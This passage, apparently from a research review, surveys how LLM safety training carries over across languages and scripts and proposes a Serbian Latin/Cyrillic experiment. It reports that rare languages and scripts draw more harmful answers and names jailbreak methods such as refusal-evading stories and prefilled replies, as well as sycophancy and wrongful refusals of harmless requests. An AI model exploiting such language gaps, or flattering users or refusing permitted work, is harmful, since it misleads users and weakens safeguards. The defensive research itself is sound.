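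Yet safety training can also reduce harmful answers in languages it didn't include. In the 16 test languages that Neuwinger and colleagues left out of training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in Apertus and from 16.0% to 2.1% in Llama, compared with 1.1% and 2.0% in the languages included in training. Apertus remained weaker in some languages, giving harmful answers to 9.7% of requests in Zulu and 6.9% in Hausa. The models had also been through their developers' safety training, which may have covered some of the 16 languages.

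Developers with a limited budget might choose forms that are unlike one another. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a model only on Portuguese examples, it gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests in Spanish but 26.1% in Latvian. Adding a second Romance language would probably help less than adding a Baltic one. It is unknown whether the training would carry over to a new script in the same language as well as it did to Spanish or as poorly as it did to Latvian.

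A few hundred examples per form may be enough for a model that already has the relevant concept. In the final stage of training Apertus, Neuwinger and colleagues used 5,088 pairs of responses to harmful requests, an average of about 116 per language. The rate of harmful answers fell from 3.0% to 1.4%, but the model had already been fine-tuned on far more data. Bandarkar and colleagues slightly improved recall of facts across scripts with only a few hundred examples. To find the minimum number needed for refusals, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with, say, 0, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples in the new form.

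### Training for the same response

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to one version of a prompt as it already responds to another. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied it to prompts with and without a misleading addition, such as a story designed to get around a refusal or a hint that the user prefers a wrong answer. The model answers the clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer to the altered one. A variant trains the model to have similar activations on both prompts.

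The answers must come from the current model. Answers saved from an older model would teach it to imitate the older one, which may have had different abilities and habits.

According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), matching answers and matching activations reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by similar amounts, but matching answers worked better against attempts to get around refusals. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to attention patterns and other kinds of manipulation, such as starting the model's reply for it. This research mainly concerns changes in a request's framing. To apply it to scripts, a developer could use a request in Latin-script Serbian as the clean prompt and its Cyrillic conversion as the altered one.

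There is more direct evidence from translated prompts. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, worked out what a model's answers should look like after such training. (This is a different team from the one that followed how OLMo learned facts.) Let $\rho$ be the original model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer, with $x'$ and $y'$ their translations. The ideal model is

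$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\,\rho(y' \mid x')^{\beta}$$

The probability of an answer depends on how likely the original model was to give it in each language. Each language has its own exponent $\beta$, which sets how strongly the other language counts. If the two exponents multiply to 1 and translation is exactly reversible, the model ranks the possible answers identically in both languages. Translation between languages is rarely exactly reversible, but conversion between the two Serbian alphabets nearly is.

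Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with 95% probability in English and 30% in romanized Hindi. If both exponents are 1, the weight for refusing is $0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.285$ and the weight for complying is $0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.035$, so the probability of refusal becomes $0.285/0.320$, or 89%, in either form. Refusal becomes much more likely in Hindi but slightly less likely in English. With an exponent of 0.1 for English and 10 for Hindi, the probability stays at about 95% in English and rises to almost 100% in Hindi.

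Liu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions rather than refusals and found the same trade-off. With equal exponents for English and Swahili, accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points in Swahili but fell by 4.8 in English. When they used exponents of 0.1 and 10 to protect English, accuracy rose by 4.2 points in Swahili and remained stable in English.

The method also needed little data. After training on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, a 14-billion-parameter model gave more consistent answers in other subjects too. In anatomy, its consistency score rose from 59 to 70 out of 100. This score measures how similarly the model ranks the possible answers in two languages. If refusals carry over between topics in the same way, a developer might need matched prompts on only some harmful topics, but this remains to be tested.

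Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to refusals in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. One copy of the model, the student, receives a harmful request in a rare language. Another copy, the teacher, also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the rare language. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

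The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Across ten test languages, the share of unsafe or unusable answers from Llama 3 8B fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Developers need translated requests but no written responses. Qin and colleagues estimate that written responses would cost $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for training on preferred and rejected responses.

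The English version of the request was important. When the teacher received a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and reasoning instruction, 11.6% of answers were still unsafe or unusable, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. The full method left accuracy unchanged.

Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already has in at least one form. Qin and colleagues note that their method depends on strong safeguards in the main language. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless question in English, the training could teach it to refuse in Swahili too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

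### Differences worth keeping

Some answers, such as emergency numbers, should differ between forms. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural and linguistic differences. If a user asks for help with suicidal thoughts, the model should respond with the same care in Hindi and Urdu, but an Indian helpline is of little use to someone in Pakistan. A developer could therefore require the same decision in both forms, such as whether to refuse, without requiring the same text.

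The form of a question only roughly indicates where the user lives, and the choice between scripts of one language may not indicate it at all. If the answer depends on the country, training examples can state where the user lives, as in "I live in Lahore", and include the same country in several forms. The model can then learn to vary its answer with the stated location rather than with the script of the question.

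Harmful requests can also be local, so translating an English safety set is not enough. Neuwinger and colleagues filled some of their templates with groups, events and institutions from each language's culture. When the wording was otherwise identical, the local and generic versions got harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that got a harmful answer in at least one version got one in both. A developer can add local examples to each language and still match the labels by pairing every harmful local request with a harmless one about the same culture.

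### Testing with a held-out form

To find out whether a training recipe makes behaviour hold across forms, a developer has to test a form that alignment training left out. The two Serbian alphabets suit this well because converting a prompt from one to the other gives an almost perfect match. All the alignment data could be in English and Latin-script Serbian, with Cyrillic only in the pretraining data and the final test.

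The starting model should have had no earlier safety training in Cyrillic, which rules out most finished assistants. Four versions of a 10,000-example dataset would separate the effects of labels, shares and direct coverage:

| Version | English | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8,000 (40% refusals) | 2,000 (40% refusals) | None |
| Mismatched labels | 8,000 (50% refusals) | 2,000 (no refusals) | None |
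| Equal shares | 5,000 (40% refusals) | 5,000 (40% refusals) | None |
| Direct coverage | 8,000 (40% refusals) | 1,000 (40% refusals) | 1,000 (40% refusals) |

Every version has 4,000 refusals in total, so differences between models can't come from the number of refusals they saw. The version with direct coverage includes some Cyrillic training, so it shows how well a model can do with that training and how far the others fall short. To test pretraining choices, such as the amount of Cyrillic text or code-switching, researchers would keep the baseline alignment data and change only the pretraining corpus.

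The test needs harmful requests and similar harmless ones, each in both alphabets. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in each alphabet, but wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests in Latin and 40% in Cyrillic. Someone who tested only harmful requests would conclude that the model's behaviour had transferred perfectly.

Unusable replies should be counted separately from unsafe ones. After Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, 63.8% of its Swahili replies counted as failures, but only 6.7% of all replies were unsafe and the other 57.1% were unusable. More refusal training would not fix the unusable replies if the model can't write Swahili.

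With 500 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, and any variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. Researchers should therefore train each version several times and compare the two alphabets prompt by prompt.

The case for matching labels would be much stronger if the baseline refused more harmful Cyrillic requests than the version with mismatched labels, without refusing more harmless ones. If equal shares made little difference, that would support giving matching labels priority over equal counts. The experiment would then be worth repeating with native and romanized Hindi, where the model can't rely on an exact match between letters.
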